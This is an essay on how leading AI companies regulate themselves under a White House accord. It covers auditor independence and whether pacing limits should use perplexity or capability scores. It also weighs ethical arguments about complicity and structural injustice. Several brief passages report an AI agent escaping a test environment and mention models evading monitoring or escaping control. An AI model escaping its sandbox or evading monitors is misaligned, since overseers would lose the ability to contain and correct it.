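*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had adopted a charter in October, but the companies write the standards. Each of the six sets its own minimum internal standards, and they have agreed to meet regularly to work out common ones. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The six are therefore rule-makers as well as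 competitors. Companies also help write the technical standards for the EU's AI Act, but the law sets the duties those standards must meet.

Two gaps make the promises easier to keep than they look. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the December meeting, points out that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" the controls must monitor. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who starts in the summer.

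The companies also choose their own auditors, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how this can make audits less reliable. Factories there hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and their factories cut pollution. AI auditors may be more careful, since few organisations do this work and their reputations depend on it. But the six companies could remove the doubt without a new law by letting the task force assign auditors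 and paying into a common fund.

### How to measure a limit

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman suggested a stricter measure than audits, in which companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

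OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick called perplexity. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. (Strictly, it predicts pieces of words.) Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

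For four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. The logarithm of perplexity is called the pretraining loss, and lower is better for both.

On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he named three drawbacks. The most important is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss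 would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. He thinks they would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

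Either measure could favour the company proposing it. A limit on loss would be hardest on companies that depend on pretraining and easiest on those that gain most from reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, so Kaplan was objecting to a measure that would have missed much of his own company's work. A limit on overall capability would stop the leading company first, and Karpf thought in September that Anthropic was winning the race. But a company can make a finished model look weaker than it is by testing it badly, so Kaplan's measure would need outside testers too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sensibly considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

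The form of the limit matters as much as the measure it uses. Suppose the leading company's model scores 100 and its rival's scores 90. If both gain 10 points a month, the rival is a month behind.

- If they agree on a ceiling of 110, the leader stops after one month and the rival catches up a month later.
- If they agree to gain only 5 points a month, the rival stays 10 points behind and needs two months to reach the leader's present score.

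In the example, a ceiling eliminates the leader's lead, while a speed limit makes it last twice as long. OpenAI has proposed ceilings. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a speed limit on AI that improves itself, along with wider measures to pace the industry. This is what one would expect if each company were protecting its position, but the example assumes that both companies improve equally fast. A speed limit also hurts a leader that is pulling away.

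### Is the company really trapped?

The game between two firms showed that a company that cannot stop alone should welcome a rule that stops everyone. The proposals above are some evidence of this, but companies can easily talk about rules. Better evidence is whether a company supports rules that would bind it, discloses what it lobbies for, and gives anything up before its rivals do.

**Binding rules.** Anthropic does fairly well on binding rules, and its position has become stricter. In January 2026 Amodei thought transparency laws were the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In November he called for laws on risk assessment, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, and the pace of development. OpenAI's record is more mixed. In a 2023 post on the governance of superintelligence, it wrote that decisions about the most powerful systems "must have strong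 public oversight". It then opposed California's SB 1047, and Brockman helped to fund a campaign against strict state laws. In November OpenAI proposed that companies agree with one another, and the Accord is not binding. Meta signed the Accord but had refused to sign the EU's voluntary code, which had a law behind it.

Companies that lobby in the United States have to report which bills they lobbied on and what they spent, but not what they asked for. A chief executive may therefore write an essay favouring regulation in general while the company's lobbyists oppose a particular clause without the public knowing. Anthropic published its letters on SB 1047 in 2024, so anyone could read and dispute its request to remove penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. OpenAI's 2022 paper on the AI Act became public only through a request for documents. Any company could publish each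 amendment it sends to legislators, and its rivals would learn very little from them.

In September, when one of its agents had escaped from a test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". A pause after an accident is weaker evidence than one beforehand, because any careful company would want to know what went wrong. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores was more voluntary, and Pachocki acknowledged that the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. Anthropic gave outside evaluators ongoing access without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei disclosed a delay in training, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

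Outsiders cannot easily tell how large these costs were. When the non-profit METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's progress that autumn, most of the staff involved judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Readers of the public version could not see most of the evidence, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) complains. The finding supports Amodei's warning that progress is accelerating, but it also means that Anthropic was speeding up while calling more loudly than any other company for a slower pace.

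These costs suggest that the companies are sincere, but they also weaken the companies' claim. If OpenAI could pause its best models and stay among the leaders, a company can slow down alone to some extent. Rivals make doing so expensive, but the company's owners decide how much they are willing to lose. Amodei wrote in January that the "trap" was the amount of money at stake, which Quartz read partly as a statement of his company's position.

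### A realistic start or a closed club?

Congress had passed none of the AI bills by early December, so only a voluntary agreement could take effect within weeks. The companies know where their models have gone wrong, and they can try out audits before legislators write the details into law. The Accord's signatories accept that such legislation may eventually make sense. Biologists also set an encouraging precedent. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and in 1976 the US government issued rules for the research it funded.

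But few of those biologists stood to lose a market by waiting. A closer comparison is Responsible Care, a safety programme that the American chemical industry started after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical companies did. If nobody can expel or fine a member, it can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. The Accord's outside auditors are a safeguard that the early programme lacked, provided somebody publishes their findings.

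Karpf objects instead that the AI industry should not be allowed to regulate itself, least of all under the guidance of a company that was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, by the blogger Trent (2026), calls the language of pacing a "moat" that protects the leaders from newcomers.

A purely voluntary agreement gives AI companies little protection from competition, because it doesn't bind newcomers. If six companies slow down, a seventh can overtake them. Turning the six companies' standards into law can put newcomers at a disadvantage, because the six will already have the staff and auditors, while a newcomer will have to pay for everything at once. But the six are likely to want such a law even if their only worry is being overtaken, so asking for one does not show that they want to keep newcomers out. The content of the law is better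 evidence. A law that exempts small developers, as SB 53 does, and lets outsiders help write the tests gives the leaders much less protection.

Competition law creates a further difficulty, because an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly would look much like a cartel. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A narrow exemption could let companies agree on safety thresholds while still forbidding them to discuss prices or divide up customers. OpenAI has written that no one company "or oligopoly" should control the economy, which is a good reason for someone other than the six companies to write the rules. The voluntary promises are worth having for a year or two, but the longer they take the place of a law, the more the eventual law will resemble what the six already do.

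### "If I don't, someone else will"

An individual engineer may make the same argument as the companies, thinking the race reckless but reasoning that the model will exist whether or not she works on it. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this reasoning in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health and small children, who struggles to find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that the job would otherwise go to a chemist without scruples who would pursue the work with more zeal.

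If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this answer left out **integrity**, by which he meant the link between a person's actions and the commitments that make their life their own. Under a theory that requires George to drop his deepest conviction whenever someone else's plans make that useful, he is little more than a channel for other people's choices. Williams also thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as distinct from what others do because we refused.

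In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover separated two excuses that people often confuse. One is that a single contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. In one raid, each bandit takes a whole bowl. In the next, each takes one bean from every bowl, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that we have to count tiny harms as fractions of a larger one.

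This example doesn't refute the other excuse, that someone else will do it anyway. Glover had little sympathy for refusing merely to keep one's hands clean. But he insisted on counting the side effects. A refusal may encourage others to refuse, and a person who takes part once may find it harder to object the next time.

The excuse that someone else will do the work also depends on how replaceable a person is. Suppose a researcher would add 10 units of progress a year and the next candidate would add 9. If she turns the job down and it stays empty for six months, the company gets only 4.5 units in the first year, a loss of 5.5, and loses 1 unit a year after that. The effect is much smaller than her whole contribution, but it isn't zero. It is larger if her skills are rare or if others refuse with her, because the company then has more trouble replacing her.

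George, by contrast, would reduce harm by taking the job, because his replacement would do more harm than he would. The same may be true of a safety researcher whose replacement would be less careful. This is a respectable reason to take a job, but also a tempting one, because almost everyone thinks they have more scruples than the next candidate.

Anthropic's founding argument is George's on a larger scale. Amodei writes that a careful company can reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". But George's taking the job would not have made his rival work faster, whereas a new AI company gives the others one more competitor to outrun. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Unlike George, a company can also negotiate with the rival that would take its place, or ask for a law that binds it.

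Arguments from complicity do not depend on these calculations. Christopher Kutz's principle applies to an engineer who trains a model, as it did to the bomber crews over Dresden. She may still be right to stay if she does enough good from inside, but she cannot disclaim responsibility for the result by arguing that someone else would have taken her place.

On Trent's account, two Anthropic researchers with similar beliefs made different decisions. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that people who build these systems believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads work on making models behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the risk above 10 percent within ten years, but stayed. Appealing to integrity does not settle which of them was right, because whether leaving betrays a person's deepest commitment may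 depend on whether that commitment is to making AI safer or to having no part in building it.

### Pushing against the limits of a job

Robin Zheng offers advice for those who stay. In *What Is My Role in Changing the System?* (2018), she argues that Iris Marion Young's account of shared responsibility leaves each person unsure what to do. She answers that people bear this responsibility through their social roles, such as parent, teacher or manager. A structure exists only because people keep performing their roles, and other people's expectations hold them to the usual performance. But each person also has some idea of how to perform their role well, and can push against its limits to do so. If enough people do this, the structure changes.

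A tester at an AI company might refuse to shorten a safety test to meet a release date, and a recruiter might tell candidates which safety promises the company has dropped. Neither has to be a hero, and both know from their work where pushing for change could make a difference. Zheng's account has less to offer someone whose role is harmful however well they perform it. Managers can also fire people who push too hard. That risk is lower when colleagues push at the same time and when the law protects whistleblowers, as SB 53 does for some employees.

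Employees and users had tried collective pressure several times by late 2026, with uneven results.

| Action | What followed | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018: over 3,000 Google staff protest against analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resign | Google lets the contract expire and promises not to build AI for weapons | Other firms take on the work, and Google drops the promise in 2025 |
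| 2023: over 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threaten to leave after the board dismisses Altman | Altman returns within days and most of the board goes | The staff also had a lucrative share sale at stake |
| 2024: former OpenAI staff object to contracts that forbid them to criticise it | OpenAI releases most of them from the terms | The change concerns speech, not development |
| Early 2026: users delete ChatGPT after OpenAI agrees to supply the Pentagon | OpenAI adds limits on domestic surveillance | OpenAI keeps the contract |
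| July 2026: 1,134 staff at AI companies, including OpenAI, sign a letter | Altman and Amodei propose a slower pace that autumn | No binding limit exists by early December |

The Google case supports both sides of the argument about replaceability. Others did the work its employees refused, but Google stayed out of it for years, and the refusal led the company to change its policy. OpenAI's employees had the most power in 2023, when nearly all of them were ready to leave together and the company could not have replaced them. They used that power to restore the chief executive, whom the board had dismissed for a lack of candour. He returned before the public had learned much about the board's reasons.

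The 2026 letter is harder to credit with what came after it. Constantin lists the letter among the calls that preceded OpenAI's proposal, and the timing fits. But the Hugging Face attack also came before Amodei's essay, and he names the attack as one of his two reasons. The letter may have mattered more by showing chief executives that their staff would not punish them for slowing down.

Amodei describes a less public kind of influence. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has a motive to believe this, since it flatters his company and his recruits, but it is plausible because a few researchers are very hard to replace. A candidate loses almost nothing by explaining a refusal, so this is one of the easiest duties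 to ask of them.

Users are far easier to replace. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States nearly quadrupled in a day after the Pentagon deal, though a one-day jump does not show how many people left for good. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the new contract terms came within days. These users had a specific complaint that the company could answer by changing a few sentences, and they could move to a rival app. Someone who wants the whole industry to slow down has no such simple request to make and no rival to move to, because every rival is in the same race. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a campaign that therefore asks for an international agreement and not for a boycott of one company.

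Investors have a better claim to the chemist's excuse than anyone else, because a share that one person refuses to buy goes to another buyer at almost the same price. Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, found that such refusals had too little effect on companies' cost of raising money to change the companies' behaviour. They advise socially conscious investors to buy the shares and use the votes. Large shareholders in an AI company that signed the Accord could start by asking the new board committee to publish what the auditor tells it.

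## What the cases share and where they differ

A shareholder in an AI company has a vote but may never see the auditor's report, while the directors who see it may have reasons to keep it private. In the other cases too, power over a rule, profit from it and knowledge of its effects often belonged to different people. It also matters how hard it is to leave a market, because its defenders often say that anyone who dislikes the rules can go elsewhere.

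| Case | Who could change the rule | Who paid or worked to shape it | Who gained | Who could leave, and at what cost | Who knew of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck limits, 1930s | State legislatures | Railways, through pressure and lawsuits | Railways | Truckers, by giving up loads; shippers, by using the railway | Truckers and railways; few shoppers |
| Clothing and data labelling | Retailers and technology companies, by contract; governments, by law | Kenyan outsourcing firms, over the bill on lawsuits | Companies that buy the labour, and their customers | Workers, by losing a scarce job and sometimes the right to stay in the country | Workers and contractors; retailers could foresee it |
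| Stock exchanges | Exchanges, with the regulator's approval | Large exchanges and Citadel Securities, against rival designs | The fastest trading firms, and exchanges that sell speed | Fast firms, by giving up their winnings; investors, only by not trading | Exchanges and fast firms; regulators by 2014; few savers |
| App Store | Apple, until courts and the EU intervened | Apple wrote the rules; Epic sued to change them | Apple | Phone buyers, by changing phones; developers, by losing most of their iPhone customers | Apple and developers; few customers |
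| Proposition 22 | The Legislature, then the voters | Uber, Lyft and other app companies | The companies, riders and some part-time drivers | Part-time drivers, cheaply; full-time drivers, by losing their income | The companies; voters who read the official summary |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, Parliament and Council together | Large American developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha | Developers, from lighter duties; sellers of high-risk systems, from the delay | Sellers, by giving up EU customers; job applicants, by not applying | Officials and companies, as a risk; few applicants |
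| US election money | Congress, within limits set by the Supreme Court | Two networks of AI donors, on opposite sides | Some candidates; neither network got the national law it wanted | Donors, by leaving their rivals unopposed; voters, not at all | Donors and candidates; few voters |
| Race between AI companies | The companies jointly, or governments | The companies that signed the White House Accord | The leading companies and their investors | Companies, by falling behind; engineers, by resigning; the public, not at all | Company leaders, who describe the risk in public |

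The people and companies that did most to shape a rule usually knew most about its effects. Apple had estimated how few developers would use its links, and exchanges could have found the speed races in their own error messages. Proposition 22 is a partial exception. The companies that wrote it knew a great deal about drivers' work, but the voters who had the final say knew little. Ignorance therefore seldom excuses those who shape rules, though it excuses many shirt buyers.

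Leaving tends to be hardest for the people a rule hurts most, such as iPhone developers and full-time drivers, so telling them to go elsewhere is a poor answer to the strongest complaints.

Benefiting from a rule is weak evidence of having made it. Shoppers and riders enjoyed lower prices without drafting anything, while donors spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections without getting the law they wanted. Railways and app companies both paid and gained, as Stigler's theory predicts. But all eight cases involve companies with a lot at stake, so they cannot show how often such companies win, or how many markets have rules that nobody needs to complain about.

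### McKeown's three types

Maeve McKeown, a political theorist at the University of Groningen, thinks that Young's account of structural injustice pays too little attention to power. Browne and McKeown (2024), in *What Is Structural Injustice?*, outline the three types she distinguishes:

- In pure structural injustice, nobody intends or could foresee the outcome, and no agent has the capacity to remedy it.
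- In avoidable structural injustice, the outcome is foreseeable and powerful agents could remedy it, but they fail to do so.
- In deliberate structural injustice, powerful agents actively keep the injustice going because they benefit from it.

McKeown reached this typology through a disagreement with Young about what a social structure is. Young held that structures exist only in people's actions, much as a language survives because people speak it. McKeown follows the sociologist Margaret Archer, who holds that structures exist before the people who act within them and have effects of their own. In Young's example of Sandy, a single mother, the landlord had the power to sell the building before he met her, because property law gave him that power. His position also gave him an interest in keeping the housing market as it was.

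Sandy would gain from stronger rights for tenants, but if she campaigns for them she may get a bad reference just when she needs a flat. A small developer who criticises Apple in public faces a similar risk, because Apple's reviewers must still approve the next update. These conflicting interests help to explain why people who would benefit most from a new rule often keep quiet, and why their silence is weak evidence that they accept the old one.

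On McKeown's account, a social position makes some actions harder than others but does not force anyone to take the easiest one. A landlord can decide not to sell, though this leaves him somewhat worse off. Many people's choices then combine into a new structure, often one that none of them wanted. Leading the Future, for example, spent heavily and ended up facing bills that leave stronger state laws in force.

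### Sorting the eight cases

None of the eight cases is clearly a pure injustice, partly because a powerful company appears in each. The speed race on stock exchanges came closest. Nobody had to plan it, but by 2014 economists had taken both the problem and a remedy to regulators, and from then on the race was avoidable. So research can change an injustice's type by making the harm foreseeable and identifying someone who could fix it. It is unclear whether an ordinary saver's loss of a few pence is an injustice at all.

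Apple's fee on linked purchases is the best example of the deliberate type, because Apple's own planning documents show that it chose terms it expected to deter developers. The Texas and Louisiana limits on trucks serving two railway stations are also of this type if the railways asked for them, as Stigler inferred. Other truck limits are harder to classify, because they also protected roads. In Proposition 22, the clause on bargaining laws looks deliberate, for the same reasons that made it hard to defend on Heath's view, but the clause on choosing hours gave many drivers something they wanted.

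The injustice in the clothing trade is mostly avoidable, because the largest retailers have the foresight and means that McKeown's definition requires. The moderators' working conditions in Nairobi are at least avoidable, because Meta could have set terms for their care in its contracts. The Kenyan bill is closer to deliberate injustice by whoever asked for it, although its supporters may sincerely believe it will create jobs. The injustice caused by delaying the EU's AI Act was also avoidable. Officials could foresee that some job applicants would go without protection, though they could vote for more time without wanting that.

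*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies McKeown's types to AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. High scores bring citations, customers and trust, and these go increasingly to well-funded companies. Smaller laboratories fall behind, and poorly paid workers write and label many of the questions. Branford and Kraft assume that most researchers want better tests, and they classify the injustice as avoidable. But some of their evidence concerns deliberate conduct. OpenAI funded a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath and agreed with its maker, Epoch AI, to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI released a model that did well on it. So one company can act wrongly within a practice that most participants would be glad to improve.

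The classification of the AI companies' race is the most contested. Each company says that it cannot stop alone, which amounts to calling the race a pure structural injustice. But McKeown's definition depends on whether any agents can remedy the injustice, and the leading companies and their governments may be able to do so together. This is much less certain if a remedy also requires agreement between the United States and China. It is also doubtful that the main danger is a structural injustice, which puts some groups at a systematic disadvantage, because a model that escapes control could harm everyone, including the engineers who built it. The weaker bargaining position of people who have no say in the race fits the definition of structural injustice better.

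Election spending is hard to classify for another reason. Congress could require more disclosure, so the secrecy around some donations is avoidable. But unlimited spending rests largely on the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution, which Congress cannot change with an ordinary law. Both networks used that freedom to influence AI policy, but this does not show that they worked to preserve it.

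The same injustice can be of different types depending on whose conduct is judged. The speed race is an avoidable injustice by a regulator that could test batch auctions but does not. It would be a deliberate injustice by any exchange that opposed a rival's design to protect its income from selling speed.

### What counts as intending an injustice?

The line between avoidable and deliberate injustice depends on what powerful people intend. In *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, the political philosopher Bufacchi (2024) admires McKeown's work but objects that she does not analyse intention enough. He draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between what people do intentionally and what they intend. Suppose a company closes a factory to save money, knowing that 200 people will lose their jobs. On Bratman's view, the company puts them out of work intentionally but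 does not intend to, because it wanted the savings and only accepted the job losses.

Which cases fall under each of McKeown's types depends on what "deliberate" means. If it covers any harm that a company foresees and brings about, a retailer that keeps ordering from dangerous factories acts deliberately, and few cases remain in the avoidable type. If the company must aim at the harm, hardly any company acts deliberately, since companies generally want to make money, not to cause hardship.

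One way to identify deliberate harm is to ask whether the company would keep its gain if the harm disappeared. A retailer could unblock the fire exits and still sell cheap shirts, so the blocked exits are not how it makes money. Apple's commission income, however, depended partly on keeping customers uninformed about lower prices elsewhere. Likewise, the pay that drivers did not get for waiting was the money the app companies saved. By this test, Apple and the app companies acted deliberately, whether or not they wished anyone ill. The test also puts low factory wages closer to deliberate harm than blocked fire exits, because the low wages are part of the saving.

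Bufacchi's other worry is that intention turns structural injustice back into ordinary injustice between persons. According to *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory* (Bulgan and Gentile, 2024), Rossella De Bernardi asked in the same symposium on McKeown's book whether an injustice is still structural when particular agents cause it on purpose and could end it. For Apple's fee, the answer may well be no, since one company imposed it and could withdraw it. Structure still explains a great deal about Proposition 22, because the companies needed a ballot system that let them write a law, millions of voters who knew little about the work, and drivers with few alternatives. The companies would be no less responsible if these injustices were not called structural. McKeown holds corporations morally responsible for injustices they have helped to create, and asks ordinary citizens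 for political solidarity instead.

Bufacchi also asks whether an agent who gets what it wants without doing anything has power or only luck. The Kenyan bill raises this question because Meta says it did not ask for the change, though it would benefit from it. On the view that Bufacchi takes from the political theorist Brian Barry, power means being able to overcome opposition and bring about a different result, so a company that merely benefits from the result is lucky. But if legislators acted because they knew that Meta could move the work to another country, its size had the same effect as a request, and Meta was more than lucky even if it never lobbied.

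### Verdicts and feedback

Critics who agree on who could have changed a rule still have to decide what their criticism is for. Zheng (2021), in *Moral Criticism and Structural Injustice*, borrows a distinction from teaching between summative criticism, which delivers a verdict, and formative criticism, which is meant to improve what someone does. A driving examiner decides whether a learner passes, so the decision has to be accurate and fair. A driving instructor points out mistakes so that the learner will drive better, and can do this without deciding whether the learner deserves a licence.

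A moral verdict requires evidence that the act was wrong and that the person had no good excuse, and critics who do the same thing are in a weak position to blame others. Feedback requires only a gap between what someone does and an ideal worth pursuing, so an athlete can correct a better teammate. Zheng applies this to a professor at an elite university who can take research leave only because badly paid temporary lecturers cover her classes. Giving up the leave would not end the system that underpays them, but a colleague can still ask whether she heard about the lecturers' rally without suggesting that she has done anything blameworthy.

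This kind of feedback suits most ordinary participants. Someone who tells a part-time driver what full-time drivers lost under Proposition 22 does not need to prove that the part-time driver voted carelessly. Verdicts become fair when people organise and turn a vague duty into a definite one. If garment workers ask customers to boycott a particular brand until it accepts inspections, a customer who knows this and buys the brand anyway has ignored a clear request. Even then, Zheng thinks such requests add up to more than one person can meet, so missing some is normal.

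Rule-makers deserve blame more often than participants do, because an official's duties are usually clearer than a shopper's. Gerald Ford could have let the trucking bill go to a vote, and blaming him requires no theory about society as a whole. When rule-makers make an honest misjudgment, as the SEC did in its early hope that exchanges would end the speed race themselves, they should get feedback instead.

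Whether to blame a company that shapes the rules depends on what it knew and did. Zheng accepts that powerful agents are more often to blame, because power loosens the constraints that excuse other people, though she thinks some powerful agents are blameless. An exchange that hesitates to be the first to adopt batch auctions should be told how the regulator could protect it, while a company that misleads a court should be blamed.

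Feedback works best on people who share the ideal and have not noticed how far they are from it, a limit that the case of Zheng's professor does not show. A company that knows exactly what it is doing can welcome "dialogue" for years while its income continues, and Apple's repeated changes of terms in Europe look to its critics like an example. Feedback to a company should therefore ask for a specific change by a specific date. If the company understands the problem and can afford the change but does nothing, it has lost the excuses that made feedback appropriate. Zheng allows that blame may be necessary to bring down an injustice, but she wants it to leave a way to reform. The contempt ruling against Apple did both by condemning the company's conduct and ordering it to stop charging the fee.

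### Punishing the player or paying to change the game

Psychologists have tested whether people's explanations of unfairness affect what they want to do about it. *Seeing and Sanctioning Structural Unfairness* (Flores-Robles, 2025) reports five studies of unfair offers in an economic game. The simplest version is a dictator game, in which one player, the allocator, divides some money with another, who has to accept the split. The researchers modified the game so that participants could pay to punish the allocator or to change the rules.

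| Study | Participants | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 | Looked at how people interpreted unfair offers | Most blamed the allocator, and this predicted paying to punish |
| 2 | 500 | Assigned people at random to a "bad actor" or "bad system" explanation of identical offers | People who heard that the system was bad paid to change the rules |
| 3 | 470, matched to the US census on age, gender and ethnicity | Repeated the random assignment | The same |
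| 4 | 404 | Examined explanations that blamed both | People preferred to blame both, and this went with more willingness to change the rules |
| 5 | 401 | Made the outcome uncertain | The same, despite the uncertainty |

The best evidence comes from the second and third studies, which used random assignment. The offers were identical, so the explanation caused the difference in what people paid for. The result about blaming both is less certain. Flores-Robles describes it in one sentence as an effect and in another as an association. If participants chose their own explanation, those who blamed both may already have been more willing to support reform.

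The tendency to blame the allocator may also be weaker than the first study suggests. Flores-Robles and Gantman's earlier paper, *Seeing and sanctioning structural unfairness* (2023), includes two pilots with 40 people each. In one, people blamed the allocator, but the tendency did not hold when the researchers added an incentive. Forty people are too few to establish much, but the result gives some reason not to treat blaming individuals as a fixed habit.

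People who had already punished the allocator still preferred to change the rules, which suggests that they were not only after revenge. *Change the People or Change the Rules?*, a paper on four of the studies, concludes that dealing with one source of unfairness does not satisfy people's wish to deal with the other. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to blame Uber's campaign and also change the law on drivers' pay.

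The game, which Flores-Robles and Gantman call "context-free", leaves out most of what makes the real cases hard. Participants knew that the rules could change and what changing them would cost, whereas a shopper does not know whether a donation will alter a labour law and also faces Olson's free-rider problem. The participants also had no history with the allocator, no job at risk and no exposure to an industry campaign defending the rules. The game had no one who shaped the rules, since the allocator only used unfair ones, while Uber and its partners wrote the rules they used. When a company helped to make the system, it is therefore often accurate to blame both.

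### The carbon footprint

A company that wants to keep its rules has a reason to interest the public in another solution. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent years designing ways to help individuals save money, eat better and use less energy. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), they concluded that this emphasis had been a mistake. The "i-frame" treats a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour, while the "s-frame" looks at the system of laws, norms and institutions. They argue that companies opposed to regulation promote the i-frame in public while lobbying over the system.

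Chater and Loewenstein's best-known example is the carbon footprint. In the early 2000s the oil company BP ran a large advertising campaign under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". The campaign included a personal carbon emissions calculator, which nearly 300,000 people completed in 2004. Campaigners, news organisations and governments then made their own calculators. Chater and Loewenstein follow the climate scientist Michael Mann, who sees the campaign as a way to make climate change look like a problem for consumers rather than for energy policy.

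Individual measures can help, but their effects are often small. Two large American "nudge units", which test small changes such as better reminder letters, ran 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. The average nudge changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. Such measures can also weaken support for larger ones. In experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, people who learned about a possible nudge towards green energy became less supportive of a carbon tax. When the researchers explained how little the nudge would do, support for the tax rose. In Japan, households asked to report their own energy-saving actions also supported a carbon tax less.

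These experiments show that an easy individual remedy can reduce support for a tax, but they do not show that BP's calculator did so or that BP planned it. Even the effect on public opinion is uncertain, because a review of many studies found that environmentally friendly behaviour reduced support for policy only slightly.

Chater and Loewenstein also suggest that people divide up responsibility, so that blaming individuals more means blaming the system less. In the dictator games, however, participants readily blamed both. The two findings are compatible if false reassurance is what weakens support for reform. Participants who punished an allocator had no reason to think they had fixed the rules, whereas people who hear about a green energy nudge may think the problem is nearly solved. The targets also differ, since a carbon calculator assigns responsibility to consumers, who have little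 power, while criticism of an oil company's lobbying directs attention to the rules.

The paper's treatment of executives is less convincing. Chater and Loewenstein advise against blaming corporate lobbying on greed, because executives work within a system that virtually requires them to promote their companies' interests. This is a fair warning against expecting better people to solve the problem. But executives help keep that system in place, as the paper argues, so it does not fully excuse them.

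### When individual action helps to change a rule

Many behavioural scientists replied to the paper. Some thought Chater and Loewenstein had set up a false choice, because individual measures can build support for changing a system, for example when people start to see saving energy as part of who they are. Cass Sunstein, who had promoted both nudges and regulation, dismissed their account of corporate influence as a "conspiracy theory". Chater and Loewenstein answered in *Where next for behavioral public policy?* that the account requires no secret plan, since each company can pursue its own interests separately, as the stock exchanges did.

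Other commentators warned against assuming that regulation works. Johnson and Dana pointed out that a bad nudge wastes some money, but a bad regulation can do far more damage. Chater and Loewenstein agreed on the need for caution and added that the worst regulations are often those that powerful interests write for themselves. They propose using behavioural science to design better rules and build public support for them, through ordinary democratic debate. In 2025 they and Daniel Connolly published a research agenda on system-level policy.

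The disagreement is smaller than the labels suggest. Chater and Loewenstein never wanted to abandon individual measures, and they cite smoking, where warnings on packets worked alongside taxes and bans. The important difference is between measures that draw attention to a rule and measures that draw attention away from it. Mara Marin, a contributor to Browne and McKeown's volume, makes a related point about Rosa Parks, the black woman who refused to give up her bus seat in segregated Alabama. Many white Southerners saw only a broken rule, but Marin thinks the refusal succeeded because other people understood it as a claim to equality and rallied in support.

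An ethical label on a shirt may leave a shopper feeling that she has done her share. If she knows the label is part of a workers' campaign for inspections, it may instead draw her attention to the rule the workers want to change.
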